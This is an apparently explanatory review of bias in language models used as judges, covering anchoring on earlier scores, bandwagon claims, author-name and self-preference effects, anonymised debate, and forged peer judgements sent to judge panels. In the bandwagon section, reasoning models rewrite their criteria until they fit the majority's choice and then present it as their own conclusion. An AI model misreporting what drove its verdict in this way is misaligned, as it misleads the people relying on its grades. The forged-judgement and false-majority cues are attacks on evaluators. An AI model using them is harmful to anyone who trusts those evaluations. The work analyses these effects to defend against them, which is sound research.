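The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the classic demonstration of anchoring. Participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw 10 estimated 25%, and those who saw 65 estimated 45%. The number on the wheel had no bearing on the question, so it should not have shifted the estimates at all. The proposed explanation is that people start from the number in front of them and adjust too little.

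Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, looked for a similar effect in language models. They work at Infobip, a messaging company, and were interested in systems that send a rejected answer back for revision and then grade it again. The old score often stays in the prompt. Their judges graded answers from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4, under three conditions:

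- Baseline: the prompt contains only the task, the answer and the rubric.
- Revision: the prompt adds that the answer is a revision.
- Earlier score: the prompt adds that the answer is a revision, the number of the attempt, and a score from an earlier evaluation.

The researchers drew the earlier scores at random from 0 to 3.99, because an answer that had passed wouldn't come back for revision. The answer stayed the same in all three conditions. The earlier scores therefore contained no information about the answer, but the judges couldn't know this.

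GPT-5.2 wrote 20 answers meant to be "competent but not exceptional", five each for summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions. Eight models graded each answer 100 times per condition at each of four randomness settings. Of these 192,000 attempts, 185,271 produced a usable score. The table compares the earlier-score condition with the baseline.

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
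|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The fall in the average score was statistically significant for every model except Llama 3.1 8B, though barely for Gemma and Llama 3.3 70B. The two increases in the pass rate could be due to chance. Claude and GPT-4.1, both commercial models, had the largest shifts. Among the three Llama models, the smallest shifted most and the middle one least, so size didn't predict the shift.

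A small shift in scores can change many verdicts if many answers are close to the pass mark. Qwen's average fell slightly less than DeepSeek-R1's, but its pass rate fell twice as much. In a revision loop, the effect could also compound if a judge rejects an improved answer partly because of the old score and so adds another low score for the next round.

The shift also varied by type of task, averaging only −0.05 for code review and about −0.3 for each of the other three. This may be because code gives a judge more to check, but with five texts of each kind this is a guess. Claude's result varied a lot between texts, with a 95% interval of −1.14 to −0.25.

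The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the earlier score, because the prompt that shows it also includes an attempt number and a differently arranged block of information. Either could have lowered the grades. Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a matched prompt with an irrelevant number in place of the score. Every earlier score was also a fail, so the experiment can't distinguish a pull towards the score from a general suspicion of answers that have failed before. Including a few earlier scores above the judge's own would have helped.

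### Whether a lower score pulls harder

A judge that treats an earlier score as evidence should change its grade more when that score is 1.0 than when it is 3.9. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4.1 grade one piece of creative writing with an earlier score of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9 in the prompt. Its average grade was 5.00 at baseline, 4.80 when the prompt mentioned a revision but no score, and 4.36 when the prompt included an earlier score.

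They also recorded the probability that GPT-4.1 assigned to each possible first digit of its grade. The probability of a 4 rose from 7% at baseline to almost 100% when an earlier score was shown, and it barely differed among the four scores tested. They call this response "threshold-like" because the presence of an earlier score matters much more than its value. Of three Llama models given the same test, only the smallest showed the pattern, and only partly.

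This evidence is weaker than it looks because the first digit doesn't show the decimals. An average of 4.36 means that many grades weren't whole numbers, so GPT-4.1 could have given 4.2 after a 1.0 and 4.5 after a 3.9 without changing the first digit.

On a summary that Kapetanovic and colleagues used for another test, the value of the earlier score clearly did matter, with GPT-4.1's grade rising by 0.27 points for each extra point in that score. This is about what we would expect if GPT-4.1 took a weighted average of its own grade and the earlier score. Its baseline grade was 4.25 and the earlier scores averaged 2.48, so giving them a weight of 0.27 would lower the grade by 0.47 points, close to the actual fall of 0.43.

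Giving another grade a quarter of the weight may be reasonable if a competent judge gave it to a similar draft, but that is far too much weight for a random number. The experiment therefore shows that the verdicts depended on the earlier score, but it doesn't prove that the judges reasoned badly with the information they had.

### Earlier labels, warnings and step-by-step reasoning

Infobip also had 441 messages from advertising campaigns, which people had labelled as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older classifier, Llama 3 8B, had labelled 219 of them correctly and 222 incorrectly. Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label the messages again, with or without an earlier label in the prompt.

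For the 222 messages the classifier had labelled incorrectly, the earlier label was the classifier's own. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.62% of these errors when it saw no earlier information, 22.97% when the prompt described a revision, and only 11.26% when it saw the wrong label. For the 219 messages the classifier had labelled correctly, the researchers invented a wrong earlier label. GPT-4.1's accuracy on these fell from 76.26% to 68.49%, and 17 of the 167 messages it had labelled correctly got the invented label instead.

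GPT-4.1 gave the same wrong label as the classifier on 65.77% of the incorrect cases when it hadn't seen that label, and on 81.53% when it had. Most of these errors were therefore shared before any peer influence.

GPT-4.1 saw only the classifier's wrong labels, so we don't know whether showing it all the classifier's labels would do more harm than good. It corrected 23 fewer errors when it saw the wrong labels. On the items the classifier had labelled correctly, GPT-4.1 made 52 mistakes without seeing the labels. If seeing them had prevented 23 of those mistakes, its total accuracy would have been the same with or without labels.

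The researchers then tried two changes to the prompt. One asked the judge to analyze each criterion step by step before grading, and the other warned it to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision information. They tested both changes on the compliance data and the summary. Each pair of percentages in the table shows the result without the wrong label, then with it.

| Prompt | Change in the summary's score | Errors corrected | Accuracy on the classifier's correct cases |
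|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −0.43 | 21.6% → 11.3% | 76.3% → 68.5% |
| Step-by-step | −0.63 | 36.9% → 22.5% | 68.0% → 62.6% |
| Warning | −0.46 | 29.7% → 22.5% | 74.4% → 74.4% |

The warning worked fairly well for labels. Accuracy on the correct cases didn't fall, though the margin of error is about 5 points either way, and the loss of corrections was smaller. With the warning, GPT-4.1's grade for the summary no longer depended on the size of the earlier score, but the grade still fell by about as much as before. A developer who checked only whether a 1.0 and a 3.9 led to different grades would wrongly conclude that the warning had solved the problem.

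Step-by-step reasoning increased the shift on the summary. On the compliance data, it helped GPT-4.1 correct more of the classifier's errors but made it less accurate on the other cases, whether or not it saw a wrong label. All these results come from one model, and the summary result comes from a single text, so they don't establish which prompt is better in general. If the judge doesn't need the earlier score, leaving it out is simpler and safer than asking the judge to ignore it.

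### The same answer with and without peers in view

When several models work on a question together, their conversation can affect a grade by changing the answer or by changing how a judge rates it. Guerra and colleagues designed their experiment to measure the two effects separately.

A model, called the focal agent, answers a question in one to three sentences. It answers again after reading the views of six invented people, who all give the correct answer, all give the same wrong answer, or split three against three. In a control condition, it answers again without reading anything. Each judge rates the revised answer twice, once with the six views in its prompt and once without them. The answer is identical both times, so any systematic difference between the ratings comes from what the judge saw.

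Four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters served as both agents and judges on 500 questions from each of three benchmarks: TruthfulQA, MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) and ARC-Challenge (school science). GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini also judged the TruthfulQA answers.

The peers changed the answers. Guerra and colleagues used a text-comparison model to estimate how likely each revised answer was to endorse the particular wrong claim. On TruthfulQA, the average probability was 14.2% without peers, 32.6% after six wrong peers and 9.0% after six correct ones. On the other two benchmarks, wrong peers also more than doubled the average, while correct peers lowered it by less than a percentage point.

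Guerra and colleagues conclude that wrong peers mislead an agent more than correct peers help it, but this depends on the measure. A probability of 14.2% has much more room to rise than to fall, and it covers only one wrong claim, so it misses cases where correct peers fixed other mistakes. When a separate model rated the truthfulness of each TruthfulQA answer, the average was 0.80 without peers, 0.91 after correct peers and 0.71 after wrong ones. By this measure, correct peers helped slightly more than wrong peers harmed.

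To describe how the judges reacted, the researchers fitted a statistical model to the ratings. It gives answer i a quality θᵢ and turns this into a score for judge j:

μ = αⱼ(θᵢ − βⱼ) + γⱼdᵢ

Here αⱼ is how sharply the judge distinguishes good answers from bad ones, and βⱼ is how strict it is. The last term applies only when the judge sees the peers. The value of dᵢ is +1 if all six peers are correct, −1 if all six are wrong and 0 if they are split. A set of cut-off points then converts μ into a rating from 1 to 5.

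The parameter γⱼ is the judge's sensitivity to peers. A judge with a positive γⱼ rates answers higher when shown correct peers and lower when shown wrong ones, and a judge with a negative γⱼ does the opposite.

| Judge | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +0.64 | +0.32 | +0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.01 | +0.26 | +0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.24 | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.33 | −0.04 | −0.45 |
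| GPT-4o | −0.10 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.17 | not tested | not tested |

A γ of 0.64 means that six correct peers multiply the odds of a rating of 4 or more by about 1.9 (e^0.64), and six wrong peers divide them by the same factor. For GPT-4o the effect is reversed and much smaller, with a factor of about 1.1. The values for the two OpenAI judges come from separate fits, so their sizes aren't strictly comparable with the rest. The signs for the four open-weight judges stayed the same when the researchers removed each judge's ratings of answers from its own model family.

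The opposite signs matter when measuring how much peers affect an agent. An agent's answers tend to improve when its peers are correct and get worse when they are wrong. An informed Mistral judge would exaggerate this difference, and an informed Gemma judge would understate it. Averaging the two judges' ratings might hide these errors without correcting either rating.

### Why sensitivity to peers is not agreement with them

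The value of dᵢ depends on whether the peers are correct, and the model doesn't record whether the answer agrees with them, so a positive γ can't show that the judge follows its peers.

A judge that always follows its peers can push γ in either direction, depending on how often the agent's answers match the peers' view. Such a judge might add a point to any answer that matches and subtract a point from any other. If it sees six wrong peers and 30% of the agent's answers repeat their claim, the average rating changes by 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. The judge then seems to mark answers down when the peers are wrong, which counts towards a positive γ. If 70% of the answers repeat the claim, the average rises by 0.4, which counts towards a negative γ, even though the judge is following the same rule.

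A negative γ could also arise if a judge rates a decent answer higher next to six wrong ones and lower next to six correct ones, even without treating the peers' answers as evidence of what is correct. Guerra and colleagues could test these explanations by separating the answers that match the peers from those that don't and comparing blind and informed ratings within each group.

The model also has no term for a judge that becomes stricter or more lenient whenever it sees a peer's judgement, right or wrong. Such a judge could change many ratings and still have a γ near zero, so Qwen's γ of −0.01 on TruthfulQA doesn't prove that the peers had no effect on it.

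In the known-answer check, the judges separated correct answers from wrong ones much less clearly without a reference answer, which is another reason for caution. Guerra and colleagues used the ratings made with a reference to fix the scale for answer quality, but the judges rated the agents' answers without one, so the scale may not mean the same thing for those answers. This problem affects the estimates of γ less, because they compare two ratings of the same answer.

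The check also helps determine how far these judges should have shifted their verdicts. A judge that often can't tell a correct answer from a myth has good reason to listen to six peers who agree, unless it suspects that they all copied the same source. In the experiment, unanimous peers were wrong as often as they were right, but the judges couldn't have learned this from the prompt.

### Claims about what most people think

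Some prompts give the judge only a claim about what the majority believes, without individual verdicts. A judge's tendency to follow such a claim is usually called bandwagon bias. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 models for it by adding an invented statistic, such as "85% believe that System Star is better," to comparisons of two answers. A judge counted as influenced when it chose the answer that the statistic favoured.

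Koo and colleagues expected an unbiased judge to choose that answer about 25% of the time, which is how often random guessing would pick it in both orders. But if the statistic favours the better answer half the time, a judge that ignores the statistic and always picks the better answer will choose the favoured one 50% of the time. A score above 25% therefore doesn't prove that the statistic influenced the judge. Later tests avoid this problem by comparing verdicts on the same items with and without the claim.

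Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, made such a comparison to find out whether reasoning protects a judge from being swayed. They compared DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, with DeepSeek-V3, and they compared a Llama model trained on R1's reasoning with the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B. They also tested GPT-4o. The added claim always attributed the wrong answer to the majority. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, on four datasets of preferences between two answers and on factual multiple-choice questions in four subjects.

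| Judge | Preferences | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −7.3 | −1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −32.5 | −3.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | −20.5 | −2.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −36.5 | +0.5 |
| Llama trained on R1's reasoning | −27.8 | −3.0 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models tend to be more vulnerable, but their figures show the reverse on preferences, where each reasoning model lost less accuracy than its ordinary counterpart. The reasoning models still lost a great deal, and GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length, did far better than either. The differences on factual questions are too small to rank the models. Each reasoning model also has identical results for history and psychology, which may be a copying error.

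The contrast between preferences and facts is consistent with Bayes' rule. In the preference datasets, the correct choice is the one human labellers preferred, so a claim about what most people prefer is strong evidence if it is true. On a chemistry question, a judge can work out the answer itself, and popular opinion adds little. The large falls on preferences may therefore come more from judges believing an unsupported claim than from weighing it badly.

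Wang and colleagues also read the reasoning models' written steps. The models typically began with their own assessment, noted that it conflicted with the majority's, and then revised their criteria until the criteria supported the majority's choice. These steps may not reflect what determined the verdict, but they show that a judge can present the majority's opinion as its own conclusion. A reader might take that explanation for independent confirmation.

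*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested one small model, Qwen3 4B, with its reasoning switched on and off. The study took 1,000 comparisons from RewardBench and added a claim that 90% of people believed one answer was better. The verdict stayed the same in 91.8% of cases with reasoning and 86.6% without.

Most of that difference has little to do with following the majority. In another test, the prompt included an irrelevant sentence saying that one assistant volunteered at an animal shelter, and the verdict stayed the same in 93.8% of cases with reasoning and 89.2% without. Compared with this sentence, the majority claim lowered consistency by only 2.0 percentage points with reasoning and 2.6 without. Reasoning seems to have made this judge more consistent in general. Random sampling could account for many of the changed verdicts, as it might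 in the debates that Ma and colleagues studied.

Another option is to have a second model check the verdict for signs of influence. In an example from *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (2025), GPT-4o-mini picks the shorter of two answers to a medical question after reading that 90% of people prefer it. A detector model flags possible bandwagon bias and describes the longer answer as more complete, and GPT-4o-mini then correctly switches to the longer answer. But the detector flags the verdict partly because GPT-4o-mini is a small model. The same reasoning could lead a judge to abandon a correct verdict that happened to match the majority's.

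*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a favourable claim about an answer can lower a judge's opinion of it, whereas all these tests assume that favourable claims raise it and unfavourable ones lower it. The researchers added a note to answers from nine benchmarks, claiming either that "92% of reviewers found this helpful" or that "87% of reviewers found this unhelpful". Llama 3.1 8B, which scored the answers from 1 to 10, lowered its scores by an average of 1.56 points after the negative note and 0.46 points after the positive one.

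A judge that followed the majority would have raised its scores after the positive note. Llama may have treated the note as an attempt to influence it, or as irrelevant text that made the answer worse. Xu and colleagues also tested six other judges. Across seven kinds of cue, including false claims of authorship and extra length, all the judges reacted much more strongly to negative cues than to positive ones. A high earlier score therefore might not have raised grades in Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment as much as the low ones reduced them.

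Xu and colleagues also looked for the effect in Llama's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while reading. They recorded these for the same answers with and without a negative cue, and estimated the direction in which the cue moved them. Adding a shift in that direction while the model read an answer without the cue lowered the answer's score as if the cue were there. Subtracting the shift when the cue was present returned the score nearly to normal. Shifts of the same size in random directions had less than a tenth of the effect.

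The researchers present this as a way to study bias rather than a remedy, but a simple detector that measured activations along these directions could often predict which answers a judge would mark down unfairly. On three benchmarks it hadn't seen, the detector ranked an unfairly marked-down answer above a fairly graded one 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a language model that only read the text. The detector needs access to the judge's activations, which users of commercial judges don't usually have.

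## Named, anonymous and mislabelled sources

Most of the peer judgements in these experiments came from an unnamed evaluator or a vague majority. Real prompts often include a name, which can identify either who wrote the answer being graded ("Claude wrote this answer") or who made a judgement shown to the judge ("Claude gave this answer a 4"). The second use is called a source label.

### When a name is useful

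A source label can help because some judges are more reliable than others. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of pass-or-fail items and reads one peer's verdict on each. Half of these verdicts come from a peer who is right 90% of the time and half from one who is right 55% of the time, and errors are independent. Without labels, the judge should always keep its own verdict, since a peer verdict is right only 72.5% of the time on average. It will then be right on 80% of items. With labels, it should adopt the better peer's verdicts and ignore the other's, which makes it right on 85%.

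That gain requires the judge to know how accurate each peer is on this kind of item. A company's name in a prompt conveys only the company's general reputation, which the judge learned in training and which may be based on an older model.

An author's name can also be informative, since strong models are more often right. But when the purpose of grading is to find out how good a model is, using its reputation is circular. If a judge grades a doubtful answer more leniently because a famous model wrote it, the model's reputation becomes part of its score, and a model from an unknown company starts at a disadvantage. The author's record is legitimate evidence, however, when someone only needs to decide which answers to check by hand.

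### Twelve models with names shown and hidden

*PeerRank* (2026), by Margalit, Avram and colleagues at Caura.ai, working with Ben-Gurion University, measured what happens when judges can see the names of the models that wrote the answers. Twelve commercial models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5, each wrote 35 questions about facts, reasoning, current events, creative tasks and practical advice, and nobody filtered the questions. All twelve models answered all 420 questions, with search results supplied only for current events. Every model then graded every answer, including its own, from 1 to 10, without web access or a reference answer.

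The judges graded the answers under three conditions:

| Condition | Order of the answers | Authors' names |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle only | Random | Shown |
| Blind only | Fixed | Hidden |
| Shuffle and blind | Random | Hidden |

A model's peer score P is the average grade it gets from the other eleven. The effect of its name is

name bias = P (shuffle only) − P (shuffle and blind)

Both conditions use a random order, so they differ only in the names. Comparing the two blind conditions likewise isolates the effect of position.

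Margalit and colleagues report that judges gave more recognisable models higher scores when they could see the models' names, and call the effect "non-trivial". They don't describe a separate measure of recognisability, so linking the effect to it is an interpretation. Several of the models were also so new that the judges had probably read little about them in training and may have been reacting to the family name. The published grading prompt includes an instruction not to try to identify authors. If judges also got this instruction when names were visible, a prompt without it might produce a larger effect.

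Position mattered too. The answer shown first gained 0.39 points on average, and the answer in ninth place lost 0.12.

The average correlation between two judges' scores was 0.609 over all 66 pairs. The formula for the effective number of votes needs the correlation between judges' errors, not their scores, so it would be a mistake to use 0.609 in it, which would give about 1.6 votes for the twelve judges.

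Models with higher peer scores tended to be stricter judges. The correlation between a model's peer score and the average grade it gave others was −0.755. The usual 95% interval is wide, from about −0.93 to −0.32, because there were only twelve models. The models also aren't fully independent, because three companies supplied two each.

Part of this correlation comes from leaving out self-grades. A strong model never grades its own good answers, so the answers it grades are slightly worse than average, and it looks a little stricter than it is. A strict model never receives its own low grades, which raises its peer score a little. If quality and strictness were unrelated and varied equally, these two effects would still produce a correlation of about −0.18. The observed correlation is much stronger, so better models may well be stricter, but the true correlation is probably weaker than −0.755.

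Margalit and colleagues also compared peer scores with known answers. The correlation between peer score and accuracy was 0.904 on 264 questions from TruthfulQA and 0.873 on 611 school maths problems. Models' grades for their own answers tracked accuracy less closely, with a correlation of 0.538 on TruthfulQA. These results support peer grading, but both checks were run only with names hidden, so they can't show how much accuracy, if any, the judges would have lost by seeing the names.

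### Favouring oneself and one's relatives

Most of the twelve models gave their own answers higher grades than their peers did. PeerRank calls this difference self bias, but it mixes self-preference with general leniency. If a model gives every answer a 9, including its own, and its peers give its answers an 8, its self bias is +1 even though it hasn't favoured itself. Strict grading can lower self bias in the same way, which may explain why a few models had a self bias of zero or below.

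A fairer measure would take how much higher a model grades itself than it grades others, and subtract how much higher its peers grade it than they grade others. For the model that gives only 9s, the first difference is zero, so it would show self-preference only if its peers graded it lower than they graded others. The problem also occurs in practice. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) traces the raw gaps between self-grades and other grades in its data to the judges' severity and the quality of the selected texts. Another approach is to count only cases where the judge's own answer is known to be wrong and a rival's is right.

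Real self-preference can persist when names are hidden. A model may recognise its own style, such as a habit of opening with a definition. It may also favour its own answer without recognising it, because the same assumptions shape both its answers and its grades. If judge C wrongly wrote that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, it will probably give an anonymous copy of that answer a high grade.

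Rewriting all the answers in a common style would make it harder for a judge to recognise who wrote them, but it wouldn't remove the effect of beliefs the judge shares with the writer. *Self- and Other-Labels* used Claude Haiku 4.5, which wasn't one of the judges, to reduce differences in style. The rewriting model may also correct a mistake or add one, in which case the judge is no longer grading what the original model wrote.

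Preference leakage is a related problem that can't be detected from the models' names. Developers often train a small model on text written by a larger one. If the larger model or a close relative later judges the small model, it may favour it because the small model has learned its style and opinions. Hiding names wouldn't prevent this. Barring judges from rating their own company's models wouldn't either, because the two models can come from different companies.

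A clean test of whether judges favour models trained on their text would train two copies of the same base model, one on text from teacher A and one on text from teacher B, and have both teachers compare the two students' answers. If A prefers its own student's answers more often than B does, the difference can't come from the students' quality, since both teachers read the same answers. It could still arise because one teacher is a better judge, so the test also needs human grades or known answers. Auto-PRE's finding that GPT-4 chose GPT-3.5's summaries far more often than humans did fits a preference for related models, but it can't separate the effect of shared training data from that of other similarities between the models.

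A model can also gain an advantage by writing questions that suit it, and anonymous grading can't correct for this. In PeerRank, models scored on average only 0.039 points higher on their own questions, but Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.41 higher and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.47 lower.

### Giving answers false names

Researchers can hide authors' names to test whether they affect a judge's verdicts, or swap them to test whether the judge is responding to the name or the text. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) compares judges' verdicts on texts labelled with true and false author names, including Claude and Gemini.

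Across all the judges, the name Claude raised scores and the name Gemini lowered them, whoever had written the text. With true labels, Claude had the strongest preference for its own text (+13 points), while Gemini judged its own text harshly. These results seem to reflect the names more than the authorship. Claude marked its own text down by 28 points when it carried Gemini's name, and Gemini raised its scores for text by up to 21 points when it carried Claude's name.

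Shared reputation explains this pattern better than self-preference does. If every judge favours the name Claude, Claude will appear to favour itself and Gemini will appear to underrate itself. A study that used only true labels couldn't have distinguished the two explanations.

False labels shifted preference scores by as much as 50 percentage points, enough to reverse a ranking, but shifted quality ratings by at most 12 points. Judges may rely on names more when they have to choose between two similar texts, because even a slight bias can then decide the result. The models date from 2025, and reputations may have changed since.

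The study recommends hiding names and suggests that using several models as judges could further reduce individual biases. But adding judges wouldn't remove a reputation effect that they all share, such as the one it found for Gemini's name.

Prestige also affects how models judge human work. *Prestige over Merit* (2025) describes a simulation in which language models, acting as the editor and reviewers of a scientific journal, read high-quality papers with randomly assigned author identities. The same paper was significantly more likely to be rejected when its authors appeared to come from a less prestigious institution. Because the identities were random, the difference can't be explained by prestigious authors writing better papers, though universities aren't model providers, so this is only an analogy.

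All these experiments change the name of an answer's author. To test source labels, researchers would keep a quoted judgement the same, such as a score of 4 with one line of reasoning, and attribute it to different judges. They should also include an invented name, because a judge might react to any name. The nearest evidence so far concerns agents that answer questions. Guerra and colleagues found that adding authority labels to six wrong peers raised the average probability that an agent endorsed their claim from 25.5% to 39.7%.

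### Hiding which opinion is the agent's own

A prompt that names no models can still tell an agent which opinion is its own and which is a peer's. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested whether this matters in a debate. They also wrote *Debate or Vote*, which presents the theory that discussion leaves expected accuracy unchanged.

Five copies of the same model each answered a question, then read one other copy's answer and could revise their own. The copies were solving problems, not grading answers. The ordinary prompt labelled a copy's earlier answer as its "most recent opinion" and then gave the peer's answer under a heading about other agents. The anonymous prompt listed the two answers in random order as opinions 1 and 2.

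When the two answers differed, the researchers measured how often the agent switched to the peer's answer, which they call conformity, and how often it kept its own, which they call obstinacy. In their model, an agent holds a certain amount of belief α in each answer and adds a weight w for each opinion it reads. The gap between the two rates is then

conformity − obstinacy = [(α_peer − α_own) + (w_peer − w_own)] / total belief

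The α terms represent what the agent already thought of the two answers, and the w terms represent the effect of knowing whose they are. When the agents are identical copies, the α terms should cancel on average, because an agent is as likely to hold answer A and read B as to hold B and read A. Without labels, agents should therefore follow the peer about as often as they keep their own answer. The table shows the results on medical exam questions.

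| Model | Followed peer / kept own, with labels | Followed peer / kept own, anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% / 39% | 39% / 55% |
| Mistral 7B | 40% / 49% | 41% / 48% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71% / 27% | 50% / 47% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 80% / 19% | 51% / 49% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 62% / 38% | 51% / 47% |

Across five models and four benchmarks, labels shifted agents towards the peer in 18 of 20 cases. Some of these shifts could be noise. The anonymous gap should be zero in theory, but it was as large as 0.157, and seven of the 18 positive shifts are smaller than that. On most of the benchmarks, the effect on the two Qwen models is much too large to explain as noise.

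But labels may not be the whole cause, because the ordinary prompt always put the agent's own answer before the peer's, while the anonymous prompt shuffled them. An agent that tends to favour the last answer it reads would seem to defer to its peer under the ordinary prompt, and shuffling would remove the effect. PeerRank avoids this problem by shuffling the answers both with and without names. Choi and colleagues could have done the same by adding a condition that kept the labels but shuffled the answers.

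Following a peer is harmful only if the peer is wrong. For Qwen2.5 32B on the medical questions, anonymity reduced the rate at which agents abandoned a right answer for a wrong one by 64.3%, and the rate at which they corrected a wrong answer by 14.9%. Anonymity therefore does more good than harm unless corrections were more than four times as frequent as abandoned right answers without it. That is unlikely, because the model followed its peer in 80% of disagreements, and an agent that disagrees with an identical copy is about as likely to be right as the copy is.

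Choi and colleagues also found that the effect of labels grew in the second round of debate. They write in their main text that it can compound with more peers, but in their own test on Qwen2.5 7B, the effect was smaller on every benchmark when four peers disagreed than when one did. Four dissenting opinions may be persuasive enough on their own that the labels add less.

### Anonymous review in LLM Council

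Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published a small program called LLM Council in 2025 that uses anonymous review. He wrote it over a weekend, mostly with AI assistance, and according to VentureBeat said that he wouldn't support it. His own description, quoted in Language Log's *LLM Council*, has three stages:

1. The program sends the user's question to several models, such as GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.
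2. The models review and rank each other's answers, with the authors' names hidden.
3. A "Chairman" model writes the final response.

According to the consultancy VirtusLab, each model also reviews its own answer, so without anonymity a model could vote for its own answer. With anonymity, it may still do so if it recognises its own style or repeats the answer's mistakes when judging it.

The chairman, whose role is close to a meta-judge's, needs anonymised answers just as the reviewers do. If its prompt includes the models' names, it can favour a well-known model even after a fair review.

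When models review one another under neutral labels, the program that assigns the labels can keep a private list of which model each one stands for. After the reviews are in, a developer can use the list to check whether any model always ranks itself first, or to find which model produced a strange verdict.

### Keeping a track record without names

A panel whose judges vote separately can mostly avoid the conflict between keeping judges anonymous and using their track records. The judges never need to see a name, because the program that combines their votes records which judge gave each verdict and can weight it by that judge's accuracy on items with known answers. The conflict remains when judges read each other's judgements, because they have to decide how seriously to take each one.

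Among the studies above, only a small one by Choi and colleagues tested this drawback. They gave copies of Qwen2.5 7B different roles on medical questions. Without anonymity, agents followed the "Doctor" in 52% of disagreements and a general "Assistant" in 64%. Anonymity lowered both rates by about a third, to 35% and 43%. Choi and colleagues conclude that hiding identities did little to stop agents from using expertise.

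The test is weak evidence either way. The two roles were about equally accurate, at around 80%, so there was little difference in expertise to use. The published standard prompt also doesn't mention a peer's role, so an agent could only have guessed from the text that it was reading a doctor's opinion. The percentages are consistent with counts as low as 12 out of 23 and 9 out of 14, so the samples may have been very small. Choi and colleagues call for tests with larger differences in expertise.

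A prompt could identify a judge by a pseudonym and report its accuracy. For example, it might attribute a verdict to "judge 4" and add that this judge was right on 82 of 100 similar items with known answers. The reader would then have the accuracy figure needed for Bayes' rule without learning which company made the judge. None of the experiments described here tested this. They compared true names, false names, roles, or labels for self and peer with one another or with no label.

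A record of 80 right out of 100 is compatible with a true accuracy of roughly 72% to 88%, so small differences between judges would mean little. The record would have to cover only one version of a model and one kind of task, because an update could change the judge's accuracy. It also wouldn't show whether judge 4 makes the same mistakes as the reader.

Judges might also give the record too much weight. Guerra and colleagues' authority labels had no evidence behind them, yet they increased the influence of wrong peers, and a precise percentage could similarly sway a judge that should have checked the answer itself. If the reader only needs the judgements that deserve attention, the program could pass on those from judges with a good enough record and leave out both names and numbers. A developer could then inspect how the program decides which judges are reliable, but the reader would lose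 any useful objection from a judge with a poor record.

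## Wrong and forged peer judgements, and a check against them

A judge's track record is useful only if the quoted verdict came from that judge. A forged judgement is presented as a panel member's, but no panel member made it. Shu (2026), in *Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels*, compares the damage from forged judgements with that from real but wrong ones, and tests a way to screen them out. The paper is a single-author August preprint from Zhejiang University, so its numbers still need confirmation.

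### Seven judges and a question about the image

Shu's judges were vision-language models, which read images as well as text. The seven models on the panel, each from a different company, included GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. For each item, a judge saw an image, a question about it and two answers, and chose the answer it judged better. Shu took 1,100 items from VL-RewardBench, a benchmark with human preference labels, and 179 from RLAIF-V, a dataset built from AI feedback.

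Suppose the image shows a market stall. One answer describes the seller weighing apples, and the other describes her counting coins. Each judge does three things:

1. It looks at the image, reads both answers and gives a blind verdict.
2. Separately, without seeing the answers, it responds to a probe question about the point on which they differ, such as "What is the seller doing?"
3. It sees the answers together with a quoted response to the probe question, and gives a final verdict.

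The quoted response was the judge's own, another panel member's, or a forgery. Shu then counted the verdicts that changed from right to wrong (broken) and from wrong to right (repaired).

In 368 of 1,632 wrong blind verdicts, the judge had answered the probe question correctly, so it had identified the relevant detail but still chosen the wrong answer. This gave some reason to expect the quotes to help. But in 1,004 cases, the judge also chose wrongly without the image, which suggests that the wording of the answers misled it.

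The panel also relied little on the images. On VL-RewardBench, it was right on 80.0% of items when shown the correct image and 77.3% when shown an unrelated one. Judges that rely so little on an image may be easy to sway with a claim about it.

### The same words under a different label

The table shows the panel's accuracy when given different kinds of statement, and the share of wrong verdicts that each kind corrected across both datasets.

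| Statement in view | Accuracy, VL-RewardBench | Accuracy, RLAIF-V | Wrong verdicts repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 58.1% | – |
| The judge's own | 79.5% | 65.6% | 36.9% |
| Another panel member's | 81.5% | 66.3% | 44.6% |
| A strong outside model's | 82.0% | 61.3% | 35.1% |

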